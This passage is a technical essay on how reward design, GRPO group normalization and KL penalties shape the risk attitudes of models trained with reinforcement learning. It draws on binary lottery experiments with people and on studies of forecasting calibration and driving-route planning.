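Berg and colleagues combined the data from three such studies. When the payoffs were in dollars, overbidding grew by 0.107 for each extra unit of value. This slope was half as large, at 0.054, for newcomers paid in tickets, and 0.007 for people who came back for a second set of ticket auctions. But for people who had first bid for dollars, switching to tickets didn't reduce the slope, which was 0.110.

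This suggests that tickets work once people have practiced with them. But auctions are a poor test of the idea, because a bid also depends on what the bidder expects from the others, and a person may overbid for the pleasure of winning.

Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, had people choose between lotteries and put values on them, with no other bidders. They paid one group in tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets deviated significantly more from risk neutrality. The difference between the groups grew when participants could easily look up each option's expected value, even though that is the only number a person paid in tickets needs. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, say that experimenters more or less stopped using the procedure after this study appeared in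 a journal in 1999.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, simplified the design further. In their basic test, each person made a single choice between two lotteries, so answers could not depend on how the experimenter combined several choices into one payment. People from the same population were generally risk-averse when the lotteries paid money, and paying in tickets instead produced a statistically significant shift toward risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when people made several choices and were paid for one of them.

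The two studies disagree about the direction of the effect, so Oechssler and Sofianos ran another test with 119 participants in Heidelberg. Each token gave a 1% chance of winning €5. In one task, people chose among four coin flips:

| Tokens for heads / tails | Average tokens | What the choice would suggest if tokens were money |
|---|---|---|
| 38 / 38 | 38 | risk-averse |
| 52 / 28 | 40 | risk-averse |
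| 72 / 16 | 44 | risk-neutral |
| 84 / 0 | 42 | risk-seeking |

The third option gives the best chance of winning the €5, so everyone should have chosen it. Only 34% did, while 58% chose a safer option. The other task was a list of ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid 40 or 32 tokens, and a riskier one, which paid 77 or 2. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone maximizing the chance of the prize would switch to the riskier lottery after the fourth row. Only 17% did this, and 74% switched later. Just 11 of the 110 people who gave consistent answers made the best choice in both tasks.

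Oechssler and Sofianos also compared the results of the second task with those of 947 people who had done it for money in the same laboratory, and found no significant difference in risk neutrality between people rewarded with tickets and those rewarded with money. The published version, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), again reports that fewer than half of the participants behaved as if risk-neutral.

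None of this is evidence against the theorem. To see that the 72/16 option is best, a person has to notice that equal chances of 72% and 16% average 44%. Many people probably treat tokens like money and apply their usual caution. Practice seems to help, as in the auctions, and the participants in Heidelberg did each task only once. But inexperience can't fully explain the results, since Harrison and colleagues found an effect with a single choice per person.

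A policy gradient method raises the probability of whatever actions pass more often, so the agent does not need to do this arithmetic. The human failures are more relevant to a language model that reads about tickets in a prompt and has to work out their value, because it could make the same mistake.

### A third reward value

An experimenter can learn something about an agent's utility function only if at least one payoff lies between the best and the worst. Suppose the agent can attempt a problem, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, or take a sure 0.4 instead, perhaps by declining to answer. Since the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, we can set U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1. If the agent's chance of passing is q, attempting the problem has expected utility q, so the agent should attempt it when q is above U(0.4).

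The chance of success at which the agent switches to trying is therefore its utility for 0.4. A risk-neutral agent switches at 40%, the square-root agent at 63%, an exponential agent with λ = −1 at 52%, and an agent with U(x) = x² at 16%. Roth and Malouf use this comparison to define what it means to know someone's utility for an outcome. *Explaining the BDM* applies the same idea to measuring a person's utility for a sum such as $10.

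A third reward value also allows training to favor one risk attitude over another. To maximize its average reward on these problems, an agent must switch at a 40% chance of success, so the square-root agent would lose reward on average whenever its chance was between 40% and 63%.

One switching point doesn't determine the whole utility function. The exponential agent with λ = −1 and an agent with U(x) = x^0.71 both switch at 52% when the sure reward is 0.4. If the sure reward is 0.1, the first switches at 15% and the second at 19%. Each new reward value fixes one more point on the utility function, which can still take many shapes between those points.

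The experimenter also needs to know the agent's own estimate of its chance of passing. If a square-root agent believes it has a 63% chance on problems where its true rate is 40%, it would switch at a true rate of 40%. Its overconfidence would offset its caution, so an observer who measured only success rates would call it risk-neutral.

Because risk attitude doesn't affect choices between gambles with the same two possible payoffs, an experimenter can use such gambles to measure beliefs without knowing anything about the utility function. In the belief study by Harrison and colleagues, people reported how likely they thought a ball drawn from a cage was to be red, and a scoring rule gave them points for accuracy. For example, a report of 30% earned 51 points if the ball was red and 91 if it was white, while a report of 50% earned 75 points in either case.

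If points are money, the sure 75 attracts risk-averse people. Harrison and colleagues calculate that a moderately risk-averse person who believes the chance is 30% would report 34%, and one who believes it is 70% would report 66%. If each point is instead a 1% chance of winning $50, everyone who wants the $50 does best by reporting their true belief. In their experiment, paying people in chances to win instead of money moved reports in the predicted direction. The average reports also matched the beliefs that the researchers estimated for the group paid in money after correcting for that group's risk aversion.

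Probability weighting causes a further ambiguity. The weighting agent in the table above counts each unit of reward equally, but it switches at 54% because it gives a 54% chance a weight of 0.4. Its choice looks much like the exponential agent's. Testing more sure amounts wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because a suitable weighting function can explain any set of switching points that a curved utility function can.

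The experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the gambles. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent receives 1 or the option it chose. An expected-utility agent keeps its old switching point, because the coin flip adds the same amount to both options. The weighting agent's switching point falls from 54% to 44%.

### Inferring utility from what an agent does

Often nobody can run such an experiment, and the only evidence is a record of what the agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. The unknown is usually the reward, but the same reasoning applies when the observer knows the rewards and wants to find the utility function.

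If the agent acts optimally, the observer learns that its policy has at least as much expected utility as every other available policy. Each comparison gives one inequality between weighted sums of the utilities of the possible returns. Two of those utilities only fix the zero point and the unit, so they carry no information about risk. With n possible returns, that leaves n − 2 utilities to find, which is nine for a whole-number score from 0 to 10 and none for a pass/fail reward, where the observer can only confirm that the agent prefers passing.

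With rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, the only unknown is U(0.4). If the agent attempts a problem with a 70% chance of success rather than taking a sure 0.4, U(0.4) is at most 0.7. If it takes the sure 0.4 over a 50% chance of success, U(0.4) is at least 0.5. The range narrows only as the observer sees the agent face different odds, so even an endless record of choices at the same odds may be consistent with a wide range of risk attitudes.

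A noisy agent picks the better option more often when that option's advantage is larger, so its choices reveal more about its risk attitude than a noiseless agent's do, except when returns are pass/fail. If two options pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their expected utilities differ by (p₁ − p₂)[U(1) − U(0)]. For given probabilities, how often the agent picks each option therefore depends on U(1) − U(0) and the amount of noise, not on the utility of any return between 0 and 1.

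### Rewards in real training runs

Forethought states the same limit for AI training in a proposal to pay AIs during training so that maximizing reward teaches them to be risk-averse about money. If the return has only two possible values, so does the payment, and the best policy is to maximize the chance of the higher payment. Every AI that wants more money would do this, whatever its attitude to risk, so the payments can't teach it to be risk-averse.

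Forethought thinks developers can get around the problem, partly because most training setups that score answers as right or wrong also include other terms, such as length penalties and rewards for correct formatting. For example, an agent might choose between a short answer that passes 80% of the time and a long one that passes 90% of the time but incurs a length penalty of 0.12. The short answer returns 1 or 0, and the long one returns 0.88 or −0.12. On average the short answer earns 0.80 and the long one 0.78, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the short one. An exponential agent with λ = −1 values the short answer at 0.70 and the long one at 0.72, so it chooses the long one, accepting a lower average reward for greater reliability.

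Ordinary training on the average reward would favor the short answer here, and so would push this agent to be less cautious. But this pressure exists only when the options are close. The risk-neutral agent accepts a length penalty of up to 0.10 for the more reliable answer, the exponential agent with λ = −1 accepts up to about 0.14, and the risk-seeking agent with λ = +1 accepts up to 0.07. With a small penalty such as 0.01, the return is still non-binary, but all three agents write the long answer, so the reward doesn't favor one risk attitude over another.

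Formatting rewards may add even less. Once a model always uses the required format, it receives the same formatting reward in every episode, so the return again takes only two values.

Forethought also suggests letting an AI bet on its own success. It expects future training to include many more tasks with degrees of success, such as writing efficient code or running a profitable business. On these tasks, a middling result needs a specific reward, and the size of that reward determines how large a chance of failure is worth accepting for a better result.

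## Does group normalization change which gambles a model learns to take?

When every reward is 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't make training favor a lower chance of passing. When a third value is possible, as in a choice between a certain reward of 0.4 and a gamble that yields 1 or 0, the division can change which option training favors. Whether it does depends largely on whether all the answers in a group share the same random draw.

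Suppose a model answers the same prompt eight times, each time deciding whether to buy a share. If the training program scores all eight answers against the same recorded price, either every buyer gains or every buyer loses. If a simulator generates a new price for each answer, some buyers can gain while others lose.

### One draw for the whole group

The following calculation uses only the GRPO formula and is not a published result. A prompt offers a safe answer that pays s and a risky answer that pays X, which is either 1 or 0. In a group of G answers, m take the gamble. They share one draw, so the group contains only two reward values, X and s. The standard deviation is |X − s|√(m(G − m))/G, and the advantages are

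gamble: sign(X − s) × √((G − m)/m)
safe answer: −sign(X − s) × √(m/(G − m)).

The size of X − s has canceled, leaving only its sign. If two answers in eight gamble and win, each of them gets an advantage of +1.73 and each safe answer gets −0.58. Right and wrong answers get the same advantages under a pass/fail reward when two in eight are right, so GRPO in effect marks whichever option came out ahead as right and the other as wrong.

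Averaged over draws, the sign of X − s equals the probability that the gamble beats the sure amount minus the probability that it falls short. GRPO therefore favors whichever option wins more often, at any group size. With mean-centering alone, the gamble's advantage is (X − s)(G − m)/G. Its average depends on the gamble's mean payoff minus s, as a risk-neutral rule should.

| Gamble | Sure amount | Gamble's average | Gamble wins | GRPO learns | Mean-centering learns |
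|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 40% | sure amount | gamble |
| 60% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60% | gamble | sure amount |
| 99% chance of 1, otherwise lose 1,000 | 0.9 | −9.01 | 99% | gamble | sure amount |

GRPO looks risk-averse in the first row and risk-seeking in the second. In the third, it trains the model to accept an average loss of about 9 to gain an extra 0.1 most of the time, and it would do the same if the loss were a thousand times larger.

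Under this rule, a gamble's certainty equivalent is its median payoff. For example, a 40% chance of 1 is worth 0, and a 60% chance of 1 is worth 1. In the running example, the gamble pays 1 half the time, so it beats any sure amount between 0 and 1 as often as it loses to it. The average update is therefore zero, and what the model learns depends on chance.

No utility function describes these preferences in general. Suppose options A, B and C give rewards of (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) across three equally likely states. A beats B in two of the three states, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A model trained with GRPO on each pair separately would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Every expected-utility agent is indifferent among the three, because each gives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

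### A separate draw for each answer

The sign rule still holds for groups of two when each answer has its own draw. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that normalizing a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If only one answer takes the gamble, the answer with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1. If both take it and get different results, the +1 and −1 apply to the same choice and cancel.

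Larger groups contain both winning and losing gambles, and GRPO divides them all by the same standard deviation. As groups grow, the standard deviation varies less from group to group. GRPO then divides good and bad outcomes by nearly the same number, so the average update again favors the option with the higher mean.

How quickly this happens depends on how often the model gambles. In the first row of the table, the gamble is better on average, but enumerating every possible group of four shows that GRPO favors the sure amount at any gambling rate. With groups of eight, it favors the gamble only if the model takes it more than about 37% of the time. With groups of 64, this threshold falls to between 3% and 4%. Below the threshold, a group that contains a gamble often contains only one, and a single gamble among identical sure payoffs follows the sign rule exactly.

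Replacing every payoff r in the first row with 1 − r gives the second row, so the tipping points are the same but the directions reverse. With groups of eight, training raises the model's gambling rate when it is below 37% and lowers it when it is above, so the rate settles near 37% instead of falling to zero, as it would for a risk-neutral learner.

GRPO needs far larger groups to discourage gambles with rare disasters. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, because an extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation that divides it. For groups of eight the limit is 2.65, so a loss of 1,000 counts for no more than a single wrong answer among seven right ones. In the third row, if the model gambles half the time, about 73% of groups of 64 contain no disaster, and each of these groups pushes the model toward the gamble. The average update discourages the gamble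 only with more than 500 answers per prompt.

Other work supports the return to neutrality in less extreme cases. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) simulated 20,000 groups of 64 answers at each of several stages of training, with a reward for agreeing with the rest of the group. The average normalized update pointed in almost the same direction as the unnormalized one, with a cosine of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that GRPO's finite-group correction shrinks as the group grows. But this agreement reward can't produce a rare, enormous loss, and 64 answers are far too few when such losses are possible.

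### Why noisy pass/fail rewards are different

If both options are pass/fail gambles, the option that wins more often also has the higher average reward. Suppose option A passes with probability a and option B with probability b. The chance that A passes while B fails, minus the chance of the reverse, is a − b, whether or not the draws are shared. The sign rule therefore agrees with risk neutrality in this case.

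An unreliable checker creates gambles of this kind. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a right answer is an 80% gamble and a wrong answer a 30% gamble. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed GRPO with such checkers and found that the direction of learning depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 50 percentage points. If the difference is positive, the model improves, and more noise mainly slows learning. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial checker errors, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

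*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) studies another effect of finite group size under pass/fail rewards. If training discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, the advantages in the remaining groups are biased. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias affects how strongly GRPO reinforces an answer, but it gives the model no reason to prefer an option that passes less often.

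The sign rule conflicts with the average only when wins and losses differ in size, so a noisy reward alone does not distort a model's choices.

### Overconfident forecasts

Forecasting combines graded rewards with a shared draw. The model states a probability, and the training program later scores it against what happened. All the forecasts for a question are scored against the same outcome, because the event happens only once.

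A confident forecast is a kind of gamble. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Raising the forecast from 70% to 99% adds 0.35 to the reward if the event happens and subtracts 3.40 if it doesn't, an average loss of 0.78. But the bolder forecast earns the higher reward 70% of the time, so if a group contains only these two forecasts, GRPO reinforces the bolder one.

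Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO with this logarithmic reward. They first created 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability of "yes", drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and they used it to draw one answer for each question. A minimal model with separate parameters for each category chose a forecast from 1% to 99%, in whole percentages.

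In the second test, they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from real experiments that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time in human cells. The model read the gene's name and a description of a pattern of gene activity, then estimated the chance that turning down the gene would strongly affect that pattern. It made four forecasts per question, all scored against the same recorded result.

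The study compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Accuracy measures only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

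| Training rule | Artificial data: calibration error | Artificial data: accuracy | Gene data: calibration error | Gene data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to make the most extreme forecasts it could, 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below, as the sign rule predicts. The rule also accounts for the size of the error, because categories above 50% have an average true probability of about 75%, which is 24 points below 99%.

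All four methods reached about the same accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Tracking reward would have given a warning on the gene data, where GRPO's average reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, even though the method is meant to increase it.

These experiments are the best evidence that group normalization changes which gambles a model takes. They isolate the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, and the result appears in both a toy model and a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause, since the results on artificial data were nearly the same with and without it.

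Their explanation compares the true advantage of a forecast with GRPO's estimate. Let p be the true probability, r₁ and r₀ the forecast's reward if the event does or doesn't happen, and μ₁ and μ₀ the model's average rewards in those cases. Then

true advantage = p(r₁ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)
GRPO's estimate ≈ p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations within a group in the two cases. The approximation assumes large groups and treats a group's mean and standard deviation as unrelated. Without the division, the estimate is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true advantage.

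When the model's forecasts lie mostly above 50%, their rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen than if it does, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. Dividing by σ₀ therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake. Bereket and Leskovec simulated an event with a 70% chance. When the model spread its forecasts evenly over all probabilities, GRPO's estimates were nearly correct. When the forecasts clustered around 70%, GRPO overrated the higher ones. It overrated them even more once the model had become overconfident, so overconfidence reinforces itself.

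The simulation used groups of 1,000. Large groups don't help here, because a larger group adds forecasts but no draws of the event.

A short calculation shows why GRPO doesn't stop at a moderate level of overconfidence. Suppose the forecasts in a group lie close together. If the event happens, a forecast's reward rises with the forecast at some rate, and the group's standard deviation is proportional to the same rate. The division cancels it, and the same happens with the opposite sign if the event doesn't occur. If d is the standard deviation of the forecasts, a forecast that is ε above the group's average gets an average advantage of

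(2p − 1)ε/d.

This is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, whatever the model currently forecasts, so training keeps raising the forecast until it reaches the limit. Any smooth reward, not just the logarithm, gives the same formula if it rises with the forecast when the event happens and falls when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in simulations with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the forecast. They expect it for all strictly proper scoring rules, meaning rewards whose average is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability, but they do not prove it.

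Other developers of forecasting models have dropped the division for similar reasons. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) argues that it weakens the rare, large penalties that a model learns calibration from. *AlphaBet* (2026) objects that the divisor depends on the current policy and the actual outcome, so GRPO rescales "yes" and "no" outcomes differently.

*FutureWorld* (2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train agents that search for information before they forecast real events. The agents improved over eight days of training, as measured on 500 questions. However, better searching could have outweighed a loss of calibration caused by GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. A run without that division would be needed to tell whether it does harm.

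### Small stakes count as much as large ones

The division also removes differences in stakes between prompts. If a developer multiplies every reward for one prompt by 1,000, that prompt's GRPO advantages stay the same. Under pass/fail rewards, the arcsine objective limits how much prompt weights can differ. Graded rewards have no such limit, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.01 gets advantages as large as one whose rewards differ by 100.

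Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Plan-R1*, when they trained a model to plan routes for a self-driving car. The reward was zero if the car collided with something or left the road. Otherwise it depended on comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. After the first stage of training, which imitated human drivers, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so the rewards within them differed only on those three measures.

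If seven of eight planned routes earn 0.90 and the eighth earns 0.89 because the car brakes a little harshly, GRPO gives the eighth route an advantage of −2.65. If the eighth route instead earns 0 because the car crashes, its advantage is still −2.65. Groups without a crash are far more common, so they dominate training.

To remedy this, *Plan-R1* divided every group's mean-centered rewards by the same constant. The next table gives scores out of 100 on a standard driving simulator, where higher is better.

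| Training | Avoiding collisions | Keeping to the speed limit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 96.57 | 91.64 |
| With GRPO added | 93.87 | 99.65 | 94.11 |
| With fixed scaling added | 97.32 | 99.45 | 91.94 |

GRPO made the car faster and better at following traffic laws but slightly worse at avoiding collisions. Fixed scaling reversed the decline in collision avoidance but lost most of the gain in progress. Tang and colleagues also report that fixed scaling reduced the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%. The scaling constant also sets the length of the training steps, so part of the difference could come from step length. But step length alone doesn't easily explain why GRPO favored progress and fixed scaling favored safety.

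This is mostly an effect across prompts, and a model that could learn the best route for each scene separately would not face the trade-off. It becomes a risk attitude when the model can't tell the prompts apart. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point in 90% of scenes and loses 100 in the other 10%, and the model can't see which kind of scene it is in. The outcome is fixed within each scene, but for the model the shortcut is a gamble with an average of −9.1 points. All the answers in a group face the same scene, so they share the same draw, and GRPO trains the model to take the shortcut. Hidden facts about a prompt can therefore produce the sign rule even when the environment is deterministic.

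### An experiment with priced gambles

The forecasting experiments involve gambles only indirectly, since the model chooses a probability and not a bet. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test with explicit payoffs. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters chose between two options with symbolic names such as "Phoenix" and "Dragon". One always gave a reward of 0.15, and the other gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.25. The experimenters chose these payoffs so that the risky option would be better on average but the safe one would come out ahead three times in four.

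Both GRPO and PPO at first made the model choose the risky option more often, but performance collapsed later in training. PPO's performance collapsed later than GRPO's and was better overall, which the experimenters attribute to PPO's separate network for predicting rewards.

If all 16 answers in a group had shared one draw, the sign rule predicts that GRPO would have moved toward the safe option from the start. With separate draws, the predicted direction depends on how often the model gambles at the start. A model that gambles half the time would move toward the gamble, while one that gambles 30% of the time would move away from it. The early improvement therefore suggests separate draws, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the division because PPO and GRPO differ in other ways.

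Removing the division may also harm training for reasons unrelated to risk, and a fair test has to account for that. *RAGEN-2* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses slippery ice and often slides in an unintended direction. The model reached a success rate of 70.9% with GRPO but only 23.2% with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Because the reward was pass/fail, a change in which gambles the rule favors can't explain the gap. Without the division, the training steps were at most half as long and may have been too short. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other.

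A decisive experiment would train four versions of one model, one for each combination of division or no division and shared or separate draws. Each prompt would state a sure amount and the odds and payoffs of a gamble, and the payoff would be the reward. In most prompts, the option that wins more often should have the lower average, as in the first two rows of the opening table. The starting model should gamble about half the time, and the experimenter should switch off the KL penalty and tune the learning rate for each version. Comparing groups of eight and 64 would show whether any bias with separate draws fades in larger groups as predicted.

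The test would then use new gambles and vary the sure amount to find where the model switches between the gamble and the sure amount. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which the model reads the possible changes to its wealth in dollars and returns only the label of its choice.

If normalization with a shared draw teaches the sign rule, the model trained that way should refuse a 40% chance of $100 even when the sure amount is $5, and take a 60% chance even when the sure amount is $95. The two models trained without the division should switch to the sure amount when it reaches about $40 for the first gamble and $60 for the second. The model trained with the division and separate draws should switch close to those amounts with groups of 64, and less close with groups of eight. If all four models switched at the gambles' average payoffs, the overconfidence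 that Bereket and Leskovec found would be specific to forecasting, and developers would have little reason to worry about how GRPO shapes a model's bets.

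## Do KL penalties make a model cautious or risk-seeking?

The KL penalty, which lowers a model's score for moving away from a reference policy, by itself leaves the model risk-neutral about random outcomes it can't control, such as coin flips. But it also pulls the model toward the reference policy's behavior, including how that policy handles gambles. One line of research interprets the penalty as a form of caution, while the formula for the best achievable score looks risk-seeking, but neither interpretation describes how the model treats chance in the world.

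### The best policy under the penalty

Developers use the penalty mainly because a model that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a single prompt, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β E[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where y is an answer drawn from the policy π, π_ref is the reference policy, and r(y) is the answer's mean reward over anything the model doesn't control. The second average is the KL divergence.

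*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Making answer y slightly more likely adds r(y) to the objective and costs β[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1]. At the optimum the net gain must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could do better by moving probability from one answer to another. Solving for π gives

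π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the running example, the gamble has a mean reward of 0.5 and the sure option 0.4. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference's odds of gambling by exp(0.1/β). If the reference gambles 20% of the time, its odds of gambling are 0.25. At β = 0.1 they rise to about 0.68, so the trained model gambles 40% of the time. At β = 0.04 they rise to about 3.05, and it gambles 75% of the time.

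Only the mean reward enters the exponent, because the penalty depends on the probabilities of the model's answers, not on how the coin lands. If we replaced the gamble with a sure 0.5 or a 1% chance of 50, the model would choose that option exactly as often.

### Habits inherited from the reference

The next table shows how often the optimal policy takes the running gamble.

| Reference gambles | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
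|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 11% | 100% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 92% | 100% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

At β = 0.001, the value used for *DeepSeek-R1*, the reference has almost no effect in this example. At β = 0.1 it has a large effect, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a risk attitude. Suppose the reference gambles 20% of the time whatever the sure amount is. The trained model then gambles half the time when the sure amount is 0.5 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.36. This switching point makes the model look risk-averse. If the reference gambled 80% of the time, the switching point would be about 0.64, and the model would look risk-seeking.

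This inherited bias is a fixed amount of reward, here 0.14, so it matters less as the stakes grow. For a 50% chance of 10, the cautious model switches to the sure reward at 4.86 rather than 5. A CARA agent instead becomes more cautious at higher stakes. For a KL penalty to preserve caution at high stakes, the reference's odds of gambling would have to fall exponentially as the stakes rise.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the optimum as logarithmic opinion pooling, a standard way to merge probability distributions. The distributions here are the reference policy and a policy based on the rewards, and a smaller β gives the rewards more weight.

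However small β is, the optimal policy can't give an answer that the reference model would never give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best answers the reference model could give. It adds that a language model's probability for a whole answer can be extremely small even when it isn't zero. Training may then never sample that answer.

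### Why the value looks risk-seeking

If we put the optimal policy back into the objective, the best achievable score is

β ln E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)] ≈ E_ref[r] + Var_ref(r)/(2β),

where the averages run over the reference policy's answers. This is the exponential-utility formula with λ = 1/β. At β = 0.1, λ is 10, which is strongly risk-seeking. In the running example, the reference earns 0.42 on average, but the formula gives about 0.43.

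The variance in this formula is the variance of each answer's mean reward across the reference's answers. If half of the reference's answers to a prompt always earn 1 and the other half always earn 0, the best score at β = 0.1 is 0.93. If every answer instead has an even chance of earning 1 or 0, the best score is only 0.5, because no answer is better than another on average.

The extra value therefore measures room for improvement. In a task with several steps, an agent trained this way will reasonably favor situations in which its later choices matter. It isn't accepting a bad gamble, because it still values chance outcomes outside its control at their average.

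### Conditioning on good outcomes

A similar method does produce real risk-seeking. Instead of maximizing reward, it asks which actions the agent probably took, given that things went well. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, builds this up by adding an imaginary signal of success whose probability is proportional to the exponential of the reward. Conditioning on success then gives a probability for each action. With β as the scale of the rewards,

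probability of an action ∝ π_ref(action) × E[exp(R/β)],

where R is the actual reward and the average is over chance in the world. The KL-regularized optimum has exp(E[R]/β) in the same place. Moving the exponential inside the average makes the best possible outcome dominate.

With β = 0.1 and a reference that gambles 20% of the time, these are the results for a sure 0.4 against two gambles:

| Gamble | Average | KL-regularized optimum gambles | Conditioned policy gambles |
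|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 98% |
| 10% chance of 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 91% |

Levine attributes this behavior to a mistaken belief about what the agent controls. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the world's responses as well as those of the agent's actions. In the first row, it raises the fair coin's calculated probability of winning above 99.99%. Levine corrects this by holding the world's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which restores the ordinary average over outcomes.

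The two methods agree when the environment is deterministic, so the difference wouldn't show up in ordinary math training. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, make the same point about a family of methods that includes Decision Transformer. These methods train a model on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the episode's final return. The user then asks for a high return to get good behavior. This works well on most standard tests, which are deterministic or nearly so.

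Imitating the episodes that reached a desired return can fail when outcomes depend on luck, as a small gambling task shows. One action always returns 1. A second returns 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A third is also a gamble that loses on average. Each action appears equally often in the recorded data, so two thirds of the episodes that returned exactly 1 took the safe action and one third took the second. A model that imitates those episodes when asked for a return of 1 gets about −0.17 on average, and more data doesn't help.

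In their experiment, the return-conditioned model's best average was −0.02, while a standard value-based method reached the maximum of 1.0. Paster and colleagues also proposed a remedy called ESPER, which groups episodes by what the agent did, so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the world's random responses. The model then conditions on the group's average return, so a lucky episode counts no more than an unlucky one with the same behavior. ESPER also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, and it beat both other methods at the puzzle game 2048 and at Connect Four against a randomized opponent.

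Conditioning is less dangerous when there are only two outcomes. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that conditioning a language model on positive feedback is equivalent to KL-regularized training where the reward is the log probability of that feedback. If users praise one answer 50% of the time and another 40%, the model's odds of giving the first rather than the second rise by a factor of 1.25. The more reliable answer gains, as it would under any pass/fail reward. But if only a payoff of 1 counted as good, the conditioned model would always choose a 1% chance of 1 over a sure 0.4.

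### The penalty as protection against a changed reward

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, interpret the KL penalty as caution. They imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it. If the opponent subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each answer, the changes must satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1.

This limit forces the opponent to raise some rewards in order to lower others. Brekelmans and colleagues show that a policy's KL-regularized score is exactly its average reward under the worst permitted changes, which are

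Δ(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The opponent therefore lowers the reward of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference does. In the running example at β = 0.1, training has raised the model's gambling rate from 20% to 40%. The opponent cuts the gamble's reward by about 0.07 and raises the sure option's by about 0.03, which makes both worth 0.43. No permitted change to the rewards can push the model's average reward below 0.43.

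Brekelmans and colleagues call this guaranteed score a certainty equivalent. It is the same 0.43 that looked risk-seeking above, when compared with the reference policy's average reward of 0.42. Compared with the trained policy's own average of 0.44, it looks cautious.

A KL penalty protects an agent against errors in the stated rewards, but not against bad luck. The worst-case reward changes would be the same if a sure 0.5 replaced the gamble. An agent that is robust in this sense can also act at random. In a grid world where an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that a stronger penalty protected the agent against larger reward changes but lowered its score. The reference policy moved in all directions equally, so a stronger penalty kept the agent closer to random movement, some of it toward the water.

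### When a few answers earn enormous rewards

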